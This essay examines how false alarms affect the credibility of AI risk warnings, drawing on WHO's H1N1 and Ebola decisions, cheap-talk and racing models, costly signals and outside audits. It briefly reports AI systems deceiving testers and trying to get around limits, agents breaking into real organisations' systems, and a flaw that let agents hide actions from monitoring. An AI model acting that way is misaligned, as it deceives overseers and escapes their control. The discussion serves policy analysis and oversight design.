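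Some critics even suspected WHO of declaring phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers, because the declaration would activate some of their advance contracts. A committee of outside experts investigated and reported in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) that it had found no evidence of malfeasance or commercial influence. WHO had waited to declare phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions.

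The committee argued that critics could fairly judge WHO only by what it knew at the time. Of 899 hospitalized patients in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. The uncertainty lasted for months. In August, scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate of the death toll. By August, countries had already had to decide how much vaccine to order.

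Whether WHO's H1N1 pandemic declaration was a false alarm depends on what "pandemic" means. WHO officially defined a pandemic by how widely a disease spreads, and H1N1 spread around the world, so the alarm was correct by that definition. But one WHO web page described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and people who understood the word that way had good reason to think the alarm was false. WHO then edited some of its pages without explanation, which looked like an attempt to change the definition after the fact.

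A capability trigger for AI could have the same problem. It might correctly detect that a model can guide an amateur through building a weapon, yet look like a false alarm a year later because no amateur has built one. The developer can reduce this risk by stating beforehand which danger the trigger detects and reporting separately how likely that danger is to lead to harm.

WHO also made mistakes unrelated to its threshold. It kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010 to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy made people suspect it was hiding something. After declaring phase 6, when it had the most to explain, it held fewer press conferences.

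### Did the criticism delay the Ebola alarm?

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. It did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. In the Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015), Ashish Jha, director of the Harvard Global Health Institute, called the delay WHO's "most egregious failure" because its staff had known by spring that the outbreak was getting out of control.

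Two expert panels provide evidence that the influenza episode contributed to the delay. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO's director-general set up, listed the earlier criticism over H1N1 among the causes. The other panel, convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, saw internal WHO memos that, according to the NZ Herald, showed a fear of criticism if Ebola turned out to be as mild as H1N1.

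But the interim panel also listed many other causes, without ranking them. WHO was reluctant to challenge governments and worried about damage to their trade. National authorities denied cases, and the data were poor. Previous Ebola outbreaks had been small, so few people outside the region took the early warnings seriously.

WHO's internal emails mostly point to these other causes. *Emails* (Cheng and Satter, 2015) reports that staff in Africa proposed an emergency declaration in early June. Sylvie Briand, who headed WHO's department for epidemic diseases, replied that a declaration would not help control the disease and might harm the countries involved. A memo to the director-general on 10 June warned that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act". Officials also worried about the pilgrimage to Mecca. None of the reasons given refers to influenza, although officials who feared looking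 foolish might not have put that in writing.

Much of the delay also makes sense in terms of the action threshold, because officials thought a disaster was unlikely and the cost of an alarm was high. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) describes how experts had come to regard Ebola as a disease of remote forests that burns itself out. One experienced American specialist returned from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked. The fear of economic harm had some basis, because more than 40 countries restricted travel or trade during the outbreak beyond what WHO recommended. But by early June this had become the largest Ebola outbreak on record, and WHO should have raised its estimate of the danger.

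Honigsbaum describes another possible link to 2009. After that year's influenza "false alarm", WHO adopted a grading system to ration its response to outbreaks. In March 2014, officials recommended putting Ebola in grade 2, for events with "moderate public health consequences", and it stayed there until late July. If Honigsbaum is right, the earlier alarm may have slowed WHO's Ebola response by changing its procedures, even if nobody there feared criticism.

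WHO could still raise alarms during the Ebola delay, and it declared polio an international emergency in May 2014. Honigsbaum notes that the regulations singled out polio, SARS and new strains of influenza for automatic treatment but left Ebola largely to officials' judgement. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that fear of another false alarm may have less effect on a rule fixed in advance than on case-by-case judgement. To address the same weakness, Moon, Sridhar and colleagues (2015) recommended in *Will Ebola change the game?* that a "politically protected" committee make the decision.

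The criticism of 2009 therefore probably contributed to the delay in 2014, but nobody can say by how many weeks. WHO would probably have been slow without it. The mild pandemic may have done more damage by letting governments relax. The interim panel thought the world would have been far better prepared for Ebola if governments had carried out the reforms the influenza review recommended in 2011.

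### What the AI alarms claimed

Four episodes often come up in arguments about whether AI safety advocates have raised false alarms. Critics tend to treat them as failed predictions, so it matters what was claimed in each.

| Episode | Warning | Probability and date given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2**, 2019 | People could use OpenAI's text generator for fake news, impersonation and spam | None | OpenAI released the model in stages over nine months and found no strong evidence of misuse |
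| **Pause letter**, March 2023 | Developers were racing to build systems that nobody could reliably control | None | No leading developer adopted the six-month pause |
| **Extinction statement**, May 2023 | AI might cause human extinction | None | Governments began testing advanced models |
| **SB 1047**, 2024 | The largest models might help cause mass casualties or comparable damage | None | California's governor vetoed the bill |

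OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned ordinary misuse, though people often retell it as a claim that the model threatened the world. OpenAI published a small version in February 2019 and the full one in November. Delaying one research model by nine months was a small enough burden that a low probability of harm would have justified it. The delay probably prevented little. Two young researchers published their own copy of the full model in August, and no wave of misuse followed.

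The two statements of 2023 made much larger claims. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety. *AI Safety* gives its wording as "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Neither text gave a date for a catastrophe, so humanity's survival to 2026 does not refute them.

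The statement's vagueness is a weakness as well as a defence. Readers cannot tell from it whether the signatories had in mind a 1% risk or a 50% risk, or whether they expected the danger in five years or fifty, so nobody can check later how well they judged it. Some individuals were more specific. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who signed the statement, said in 2023 that AI could surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that nobody can call wrong before 2043.

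SB 1047 would have required developers of AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million, to plan and test for catastrophic harms and to be able to shut the models down. The bill did not assume that every such model was dangerous. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, his main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His veto is therefore weak evidence that earlier alarms had made politicians stop listening.

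Some precautions from this period look badly judged. In 2023 the Future Society, a think tank, proposed outside audits and a duty to pause or withdraw untrustworthy models, for models trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download. The proposal was a precaution rather than a prediction, so it can't be faulted as a failed forecast, but a rule that covers many harmless models is worth having only if it imposes little burden. Critics are right to hold proposals like this against those who made them.

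### Why a quiet outcome may prove little

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander defends repeated caution with the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might be unsafe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. The doctor had claimed only that each new dose might kill the patient.

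Alexander applies this to SB 1047, whose threshold he puts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Opponents argued that people had worried about models of 10<sup>23</sup> and then 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and that both turned out safe. He thinks each warning was a reason to check a new level, and that a safe result at one level doesn't establish that the next is safe.

Someone who warns of a disaster that doesn't happen should lose more credibility the more likely they said it was. Suppose an observer is at first equally inclined to believe a warner, who gives some chance of disaster at each step, and a sceptic, who puts that chance at zero. The table shows how much the observer should still believe the warner after a series of steps without a disaster.

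| Chance of disaster the warner gives for each step | Belief in the warner after 3 quiet steps | After 10 quiet steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Almost none |

Someone who warns of a 2% chance of disaster ten times should expect all ten warnings to come to nothing 82% of the time. If each precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 200, all ten are still worth taking. Someone who says each time that disaster is 90% likely deserves to lose nearly all credibility after three such warnings come to nothing. Advocates therefore do serious damage to trust when they talk about a small chance as if it were a certainty. Those who never state a probability cannot expect leniency either, because the public has no way to know how many false alarms to expect from them.

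In the drug example, the danger also grows with each step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes catastrophically dangerous and a 50% chance that it does so at one of the next ten increases in scale, each equally likely. The chance of danger at the first increase is then 5%. After three safe increases, the chance that AI never becomes dangerous has risen to 59%, but the chance that it becomes dangerous at the next increase has also risen, to 5.9%. Sceptics are therefore right to feel somewhat vindicated by a safe record, but the next alarm still deserves slightly more attention than the first.

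Alexander's argument assumes that the risk rises with capability, but does not show that the danger exists. The assumption is hard to dispute for hacking or help to terrorists. People disagree about whether the risk rises as far as extinction, and a run of false alarms does little to settle that either way. He also accepts that some warnings lose credibility when repeated. If someone announces before every election that a party will abolish democracy, and the chance does not grow from one election to the next, people should gradually stop listening.

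### Whether weak alarms use up the strong ones

People may draw the wrong conclusions from false alarms. *The Lemoine Effect*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that early alarms will make later ones ineffective. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, while the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others correctly dismiss the concern, then keep dismissing it as the technology improves.

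They add that the change is too gradual for anyone to notice a clear moment to act. AI systems have already deceived testers and tried to get around limits on themselves, but in small and unimpressive ways. Researchers got used to this, and may tolerate slightly worse behaviour each year. When models claimed to have feelings, which in fiction is a dramatic turning point, companies instructed them not to make such claims with confidence.

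This is a plausible account of how people treated claims of machine consciousness, but Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in saying it holds for all alarms about AI. An early alarm can also prepare people to recognise a later one. In the experiment on seasonal forecasts, false alarms weakened the response to later warnings only slightly.

In 2023, some people who took extinction risk seriously were uneasy about how quickly the warnings had caught on. They thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. They worried that politicians and scientists who had staked their reputations on the warnings could look silly by about 2028, after several years of useful products and no catastrophe, just as the real danger was approaching. Others replied that AI would keep progressing so startlingly that nobody would think the worry had been foolish. But startling progress can also reassure people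 if most of the progress they see is helpful. Events up to 2026 can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what would happen if the danger were still far off.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in October 2026 that extinction warnings are sincere but mistaken and harm the cause of AI safety. They expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, and see it mainly as something that makes existing risks worse. They agree with safety advocates that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended better pandemic preparation, and governments ignored most of their proposals. Narayanan and Kapoor even think that a swarm of AI agents taking over much of the internet is possible enough to deserve study.

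Critics object to what extinction warnings do to public attention. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations, which made a few headlines. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. His resignation got far more coverage than the break-ins, although they had already happened and he was warning about a possible future harm. If the public and politicians can attend to only one danger from AI at a time, the most frightening one may displace those with the best evidence.

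In 2025, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings distract readers from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. This is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individual readers. It is weaker evidence about editors and legislators, who have limited space and time, and the experiments did not test what happens when the same people hear many warnings and no catastrophe follows.

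### Polls and laws

Public concern about AI stayed high after the alarms of 2023, which suggests that the alarms did not make people stop listening. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Among researchers, the median risk estimate in the AI Impacts surveys doubled between 2023 and 2024.

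These figures show that concern hasn't collapsed, but they don't measure trust in the people who gave the warnings. Someone can worry about losing a job to AI and still think talk of extinction is nonsense. A better test would be to ask the same people, before and after a well-known warning failed to come true, whether they would support a costly response to the next warning from the same source.

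Concern about AI also counts for little if people rank it below other problems. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of people name AI or advances in technology as the country's most important problem, and they suspect that many of those people are thinking of something like a local data centre. This ranking matters more for a risk trigger than the general level of worry, because a government that has to order an expensive pause needs voters to tolerate it, and people who are mildly concerned about AI may not support a measure that leaves them worse off.

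Legislatures have become more willing to act. Newsom signed another AI safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would extend the approach of the two state laws nationwide, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. By September, *AI #185* reports, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

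None of this suggests that politicians stopped listening to AI warnings after 2023. But these measures require less of developers than SB 1047 would have. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's shutdown and outside audit requirements. The FRONTIER Act is also mainly about publishing frameworks and reporting risks and incidents. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing it, and politicians who support disclosure have not yet shown that they would support a pause.

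The trend doesn't show that alarms build trust, either. AI systems became far more capable over these years, and the incidents of 2026 gave legislators new reasons to act. Without those incidents, the earlier warnings might have faded or already become the embarrassment that some people feared in 2023. At most, we can conclude that any loss of trust was too small to outweigh the growing evidence that AI could be dangerous. That is encouraging for someone designing a trigger, but it may not hold through several years of false alarms without any incidents.

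### When a warning works

A warning can also lose credibility when people act on it and prevent the disaster, because they never see the harm that would have proved it right. This is called the *preparedness paradox*, and its best-known example is the millennium bug, a fault in older software that stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years correcting it, and governments spent billions. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that it had all been a panic.

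Countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often used the same software and benefited from repairs that others had paid for, so the comparison does not show what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

Ebola went through a similar stage after the emergency declaration. The United States offered up to 3,000 troops and more than a dozen field hospitals, and Britain, France, China and Cuba also sent or promised help. The interim panel observed that responders could control the outbreak better once resources arrived, and the worst projections did not come true. If help had come in April and stopped the outbreak at a few hundred cases, critics might well have accused WHO of repeating its 2009 mistake.

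The better a response works, the less anyone learns about whether the danger was real when no harm follows. Suppose a danger is as likely to be present as absent and, if present, will certainly cause visible harm unless someone prevents it. If nobody responds and nothing happens, the danger was absent. If nothing happens after a response that prevents the harm 90% of the time, the probability that the danger was present falls only from 50% to 47%. With a response that works half the time, it falls to 33%.

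An advocate can abuse this argument, because it would excuse every false alarm. Advocates should therefore look for evidence of the danger that doesn't depend on whether the disaster occurred. Y2K programmers could point to the faulty dates they had found and corrected. A developer that pauses over signs of hidden aims can likewise keep a copy of the uncorrected model, let outside researchers examine it, and publish what they find. If they find nothing, the developer should say that the alarm was probably false.

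## Why an alarm is believed or discounted

Publishing the evidence behind an alarm helps only if the people who must respond believe it. They may have good reason to doubt it, because whoever raises an alarm often wants a response more than they do.

### A shepherd and his neighbours

The shepherd in the earlier example stood to lose 100 times as much from a wolf as from raising an alarm, and his neighbours stood to lose ten times as much from a wolf as from coming to help. He should therefore warn them when a wolf is at least 1% likely, and they should come when it is at least 10% likely. If he keeps hearing a rustling that means a wolf 5% of the time, he should call them every time, even though they are right to stay in bed because the risk is below their threshold.

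This can end in distrust even if nobody lies or reasons badly. The neighbours find nothing nineteen times out of twenty, much as they would if the shepherd were making it up. He sees them ignore a danger that could ruin him and decides they are reckless.

Philosophers of science discuss this problem as *inductive risk*, the idea that the harm from being wrong should affect how much evidence people demand. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of cold fusion research, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing a heart attack. An insurer looking at the same test results might reasonably want more proof.

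AI developers disagree with the public in a similar way, and the risk at which each would act alone also differs from the one they would choose together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that each count only their own share of a common danger. In this model, if five equal labs would jointly choose to act at a 2% chance of catastrophe, each deciding alone would wait until the chance reached 10%.

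Sharing the cost might settle a dispute between people who already agree that the chance is 5%, but better evidence will not. If the shepherd paid a little over half the cost of each trip, his neighbours' threshold would fall below 5% and they would come.

### What a biased warner can convey

The shepherd could state the probability of a wolf instead of shouting "wolf". But his neighbours come only if it is at least 10%, so he has an incentive to say 15% when he believes 5%, and they know it. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk*, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such talk can convey.

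In the standard version of their model, the sender knows the level of danger, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose a response equal to the danger, and the sender wants a response higher by *b*, the bias. The sender cannot credibly report the exact level, because he would always add a little and the receiver would subtract it. He can credibly say only which of a few ranges the danger falls in, and each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) calculates these ranges and uses the model to test the honesty of AI advisers.

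| Bias | Number of ranges | Width of the lowest range | Width of the highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.653 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.740 |

With a bias of 0.12, the sender can credibly report only that the danger is "low", meaning below 0.26, or "high". The receiver responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender who sees a danger of exactly 0.26 wants a response of 0.38, which is 0.12 above the danger. That is halfway between the two responses, so he does equally well with either message. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one range is left, so the receiver ignores everything the sender says.

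The highest range is always the widest, so someone inclined to exaggerate can be precise about small dangers but only vague about large ones. The reverse is true of a developer that wants to play a danger down, so listeners can take its alarms fairly literally but learn little from its reassurances.

A risk trigger can improve on cheap talk because its author fixes it before seeing the evidence. *Information Bargaining* (2025) explains that cheap talk fails when the conflict of interest is too large, but that a sender who can commit to a reporting rule can still achieve cooperation in many of those cases. Suppose the shepherd will hear 80 faint noises, each with a 2% chance of being a wolf, and 20 loud ones, each with a 30% chance. He wants help with all of them. If he calls every time, only 7.6% of his alarms are real, so his neighbours never come, even for the loud noises that would have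 been worth coming for. If he could commit to calling only for loud noises, they would come 20 times and find six wolves on average.

He could also call for 50 of the faint noises. Exactly 10% of his alarms would then be real, so his neighbours would be only just willing to come, though they would gain nothing overall from the arrangement. A trigger can therefore be more sensitive than the responders would choose, but only while they are still willing to respond. It also has to bind its author, because if a company can rewrite its trigger whenever it likes, its promise to follow the trigger is cheap talk too.

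### Two labs in a race

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies this kind of reasoning to two competing AI labs. Each lab has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab warned by its rival may suspect the rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

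The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which both labs fear losing their place in the race and set their thresholds so high that even compelling warnings fail to produce coordinated action. The action threshold may explain how this happens. Suppose a safety project costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, but a lab that undertakes it alone also loses a market position worth 9. Both labs would accept a 1% threshold in an agreement that bound them equally, but each needs a 10% chance of danger before it will act alone. If the estimated chance is 8%, neither acts, although both would be better off if they acted together.

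The second result is that selective disclosure can undermine trust in shared evidence, even when a lab uses it to stress how serious a warning is. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of failing each of ten tests, and a safe one has a 10% chance. A failure on any one test is then five times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one. But a lab that runs all ten tests and shows only the most alarming result will have a failure to show for 65% of safe models and nearly all dangerous ones. A rival who suspects this should treat the failure as only 1.5 times as probable from a dangerous model. If the model passed the other nine tests, the full results would be strong evidence of safety, about 40 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

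According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. A lab that wants others to believe its alarm should therefore also show the reassuring results.

Economists disagree about whether a believable warning would slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leading firm moves further beyond what safety research can handle. Starting level with each other and with safety research, both firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing when

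effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk. *α* − *β* is the rate at which each firm's profit grows when both advance at top speed. If that rate is 10% a year and safety research moves at 60% of top speed, restraint is worth more than racing once the effective hazard reaches about 4% a year.

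Restraint may still fail at that point, because neither firm wants to slow down if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of hazards in which it is stable for both firms to race and also stable for both to hold back. Racing stops being stable only above that range. A convincing warning could therefore change what the firms do, especially if it also convinced each firm that the other believed it.

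*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, even a limited disaster changes little unless it also changes the labs' payoffs, for example by leading regulators to make labs liable for harm. The model assumes the winner takes almost everything, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the second firm still earns money and so has something to protect. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits today's market better, since several companies sell competing AI models, but it would fit less well if one company's AI began to speed up its own research.

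The content of the warning matters too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that remain exposed to existing risks after they stop. These firms hold back when risk rises steeply with further progress, but a higher level of risk at every stage prolongs the race because they have less of a future to protect. A warning that the next model will be far more dangerous than the present one therefore gives them a reason to stop, but they may speed up if they hear that disaster is already likely whatever they do.

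### The charge that companies warn out of self-interest

People other than rivals also suspect a motive when a company raises an alarm. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, discussed what they had to gain. Their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and experts told the reporter that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

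Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk distracts from harms that AI already causes, including in war. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Other critics say that regulation would mainly protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

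The companies are unlikely to have invented the danger to sell their products. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk in 2013, when he did not work in technology. People with no AI product to sell share the concern, including many of the academics who answered the AI Impacts survey, and a plan to raise one company's share price does not explain why they agree. Independent researchers may still have interests of their own, such as grants and attention, and they could all be wrong together if they rely on the same arguments.

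That reply does not refute the charge about regulation, because a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still favour the rules that suit it best. Independent researchers may agree that AI is dangerous, but their agreement is not evidence that a licensing scheme written by the market leader is the right response. Governments should therefore judge the evidence of danger separately from the proposed remedy.

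Companies have hidden their products' harms more often than they have advertised them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites ExxonMobil's remarkably accurate climate predictions in the late 1970s and the accusation by four Meta employees that their company hid research on risks to children. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals to argue that AI firms may have similar incentives to conceal or distort evidence. A developer's silence should therefore not reassure anyone. A developer's specific warning about its own product deserves more weight than a general warning about AI, because the specific warning is more likely to drive away its customers.

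### Warnings that cost the sender something

A *costly signal* is an action that someone would be unlikely to take unless they believed what it implied. An essay about catastrophe costs a company almost nothing, so a company may publish one whether or not it has evidence. Withholding a finished product costs revenue. Suppose 60% of developers that had found a serious danger would withhold their model, but only 5% of those that had found nothing would. Withholding is then 12 times as probable when the danger is real, so seeing it would raise the probability of danger from an initial 5% to 39%.

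For this reason, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss than a speech. Individuals can send costly signals too. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up even more when he resigned from Anthropic.

How strongly a pause signals danger depends on its net cost to the company. If a pause costs a company $1 billion in sales but makes it look responsible enough to add $1.5 billion to its value, the pause is weak evidence of danger. Shelving a model that would have sold badly is also weak evidence, because the company loses little. An agreement under which every company pauses costs each of them less than pausing alone, so joining one is a weaker signal of what a company believes, though the agreement may well be the better policy.

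A sacrifice is also better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he fears extinction, but other people need to see what he saw to judge whether his fear is justified.

### Checks by outsiders

Independent verification can provide this. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators with good access could see all ten test results in the earlier example. They could also report new capabilities before a company releases them. That matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can build a hidden lead.

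METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, have already carried out a pilot review at OpenAI. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses in the company's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word for it. A developer has more reason to exaggerate its repairs than its faults, so the fixes needed independent checking at least as much as the weaknesses did.

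Reviewers can examine reassuring claims as well. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the risk of harm is acceptably low. The ICML paper uses a published safety case about scheming as the basis for a simple way to score early warnings, which would give rivals a common standard.

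Some evidence is too dangerous or valuable to publish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes levels of disclosure for such cases. A developer could share a model's weights or test records with vetted researchers, who would try to reproduce the result without releasing the material. If even that were too risky, the developer could register what it was withholding and why, then release the material later. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports interest in technical tools that would let developers and governments prove to each other that they had limited high-risk work, without revealing model weights.

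An audit does not remove the reason to race, however. In September 2026 the leading American developers signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) predicts that most labs, when asked to account for their safety, will publish something, and that much of it will be fluent, plausible and impossible to check. Investors may then assume that someone has dealt with the problem. The paper proposes a small independent body that would publicly judge whether each lab's answers were adequate, with a fixed deadline and updates every six months. The body would be useful only if the labs could not withdraw its access after an unwelcome verdict.

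### Keeping score

Outsiders who cannot check the evidence behind a warning can still check the record of whoever issued it. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, thinks people are too quick to treat any unfulfilled warning as an embarrassment. She proposes collecting a person's or movement's predictions and scoring them.

Suppose someone gives twenty separate warnings, each of a 5% chance of disaster, and no disaster happens. The chance of this is 36% (0.95<sup>20</sup>) if the warner is right about the risk, and 90% (0.995<sup>20</sup>) if the true risk is only 0.5% each time. The absence of disasters therefore shifts the odds against the warner by a factor of only about 2.5. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should still give the warner a 28% chance of being right.

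A single disaster would shift the odds toward 5% by a factor of ten, because a disaster is ten times as probable at 5% as at 0.5%. It would take about 50 warnings with no disaster to cancel that shift, so we can learn little from a short record about people who warn of rare events.

Scoring also discourages exaggeration. Suppose the shepherd believes the chance is 5% but says 15% to get his neighbours out of bed. At 15%, there was only a 4% chance that all twenty of his warnings would come to nothing, so the odds shift against him by a factor of about 23, instead of the 2.5 had he said 5%. He may win a few responses at first, but about six warnings that come to nothing damage his credibility as much as twenty would have done at 5%.

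The arithmetic depends on the warnings being independent, and many AI warnings are not. If all twenty rest on the same belief about how training works, they may be right or wrong together, and seeing nothing happen after all twenty could give an observer hardly more evidence than seeing nothing happen after one. Forecasters also can't build a track record on human extinction, but they can give dated probabilities for less final events, such as an AI agent escaping its sandbox within a year or outside researchers confirming hidden aims in a released model. A good record on these is a good reason to listen to their warnings about extinction, but only modest evidence that those warnings are right.

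## What to do when tests cannot rule the danger out

Even a warning that people trust may rest on inconclusive evidence. For instance, a model may pass every quick test of biological knowledge, but nobody has shown that it could help an amateur make a weapon. A trigger then needs a *precautionary default*, the rule that applies when the evidence neither shows the danger nor rules it out.

### Danger shown or danger not excluded

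A developer can respond only when tests show that a model is dangerous, or respond unless tests show that it is safe. Suppose a model counts as shown to be dangerous when the probability that it is dangerous is above 90%, and as shown to be safe when that probability is below 1%. The table applies both rules to the three tests for hidden aims described earlier, again assuming that 5% of models are dangerous.

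| Gap between average scores | Respond if danger is shown: hit rate | False-alarm rate | Respond unless danger is excluded: hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.02% | 97% | 43% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.07% | 98% | 17% |

With the original test, where the gap is 2, a developer that waits for proof misses 94% of dangerous models. One that responds unless danger is excluded catches nearly all of them but also stops 43% of harmless models. The default determines the outcome for the 91% of dangerous models and 43% of harmless ones that score between the two cut-offs. With the worst test, it determines almost every outcome, because hardly any model scores high enough to raise the probability of danger from 5% to 90%.

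If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, waiting for proof leads to a loss of about 4,700 units per 1,000 models on the original test, compared with about 580 under the other rule. Demanding 90% certainty would be right only if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss.

The phrase "cannot rule out" also needs a probability threshold, such as the 1% used here, because no test brings the probability of danger to zero.

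### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have argued about such defaults for decades. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This weak version of the *precautionary principle* does not specify how much evidence is enough. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

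The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids action and inaction alike, because both carry risks. A regulator that holds back a drug until it is certain the drug is safe may let patients die who could have been saved. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In AI, a strict reading would forbid training a model that might have hidden aims. It would also forbid pausing, since a pause might delay a cure or let a careless rival take the lead.

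This is a good objection to a principle that ignores the harm precautions do, but it does not show that all precautions are equally risky. Filtering a model's answers about weapons is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while stopping AI development for a decade might. The objection largely does not apply to the Rio version, which covers only cost-effective measures.

Sunstein himself accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. It favours the course that avoids the worst outcome, if the precaution is not too expensive and does not create comparable dangers. Philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) sets similar limits. The threat must be realistic, there must be no reliable probabilities, the bolder course must risk an unacceptable outcome, and people must care little about gains beyond those the cautious course guarantees.

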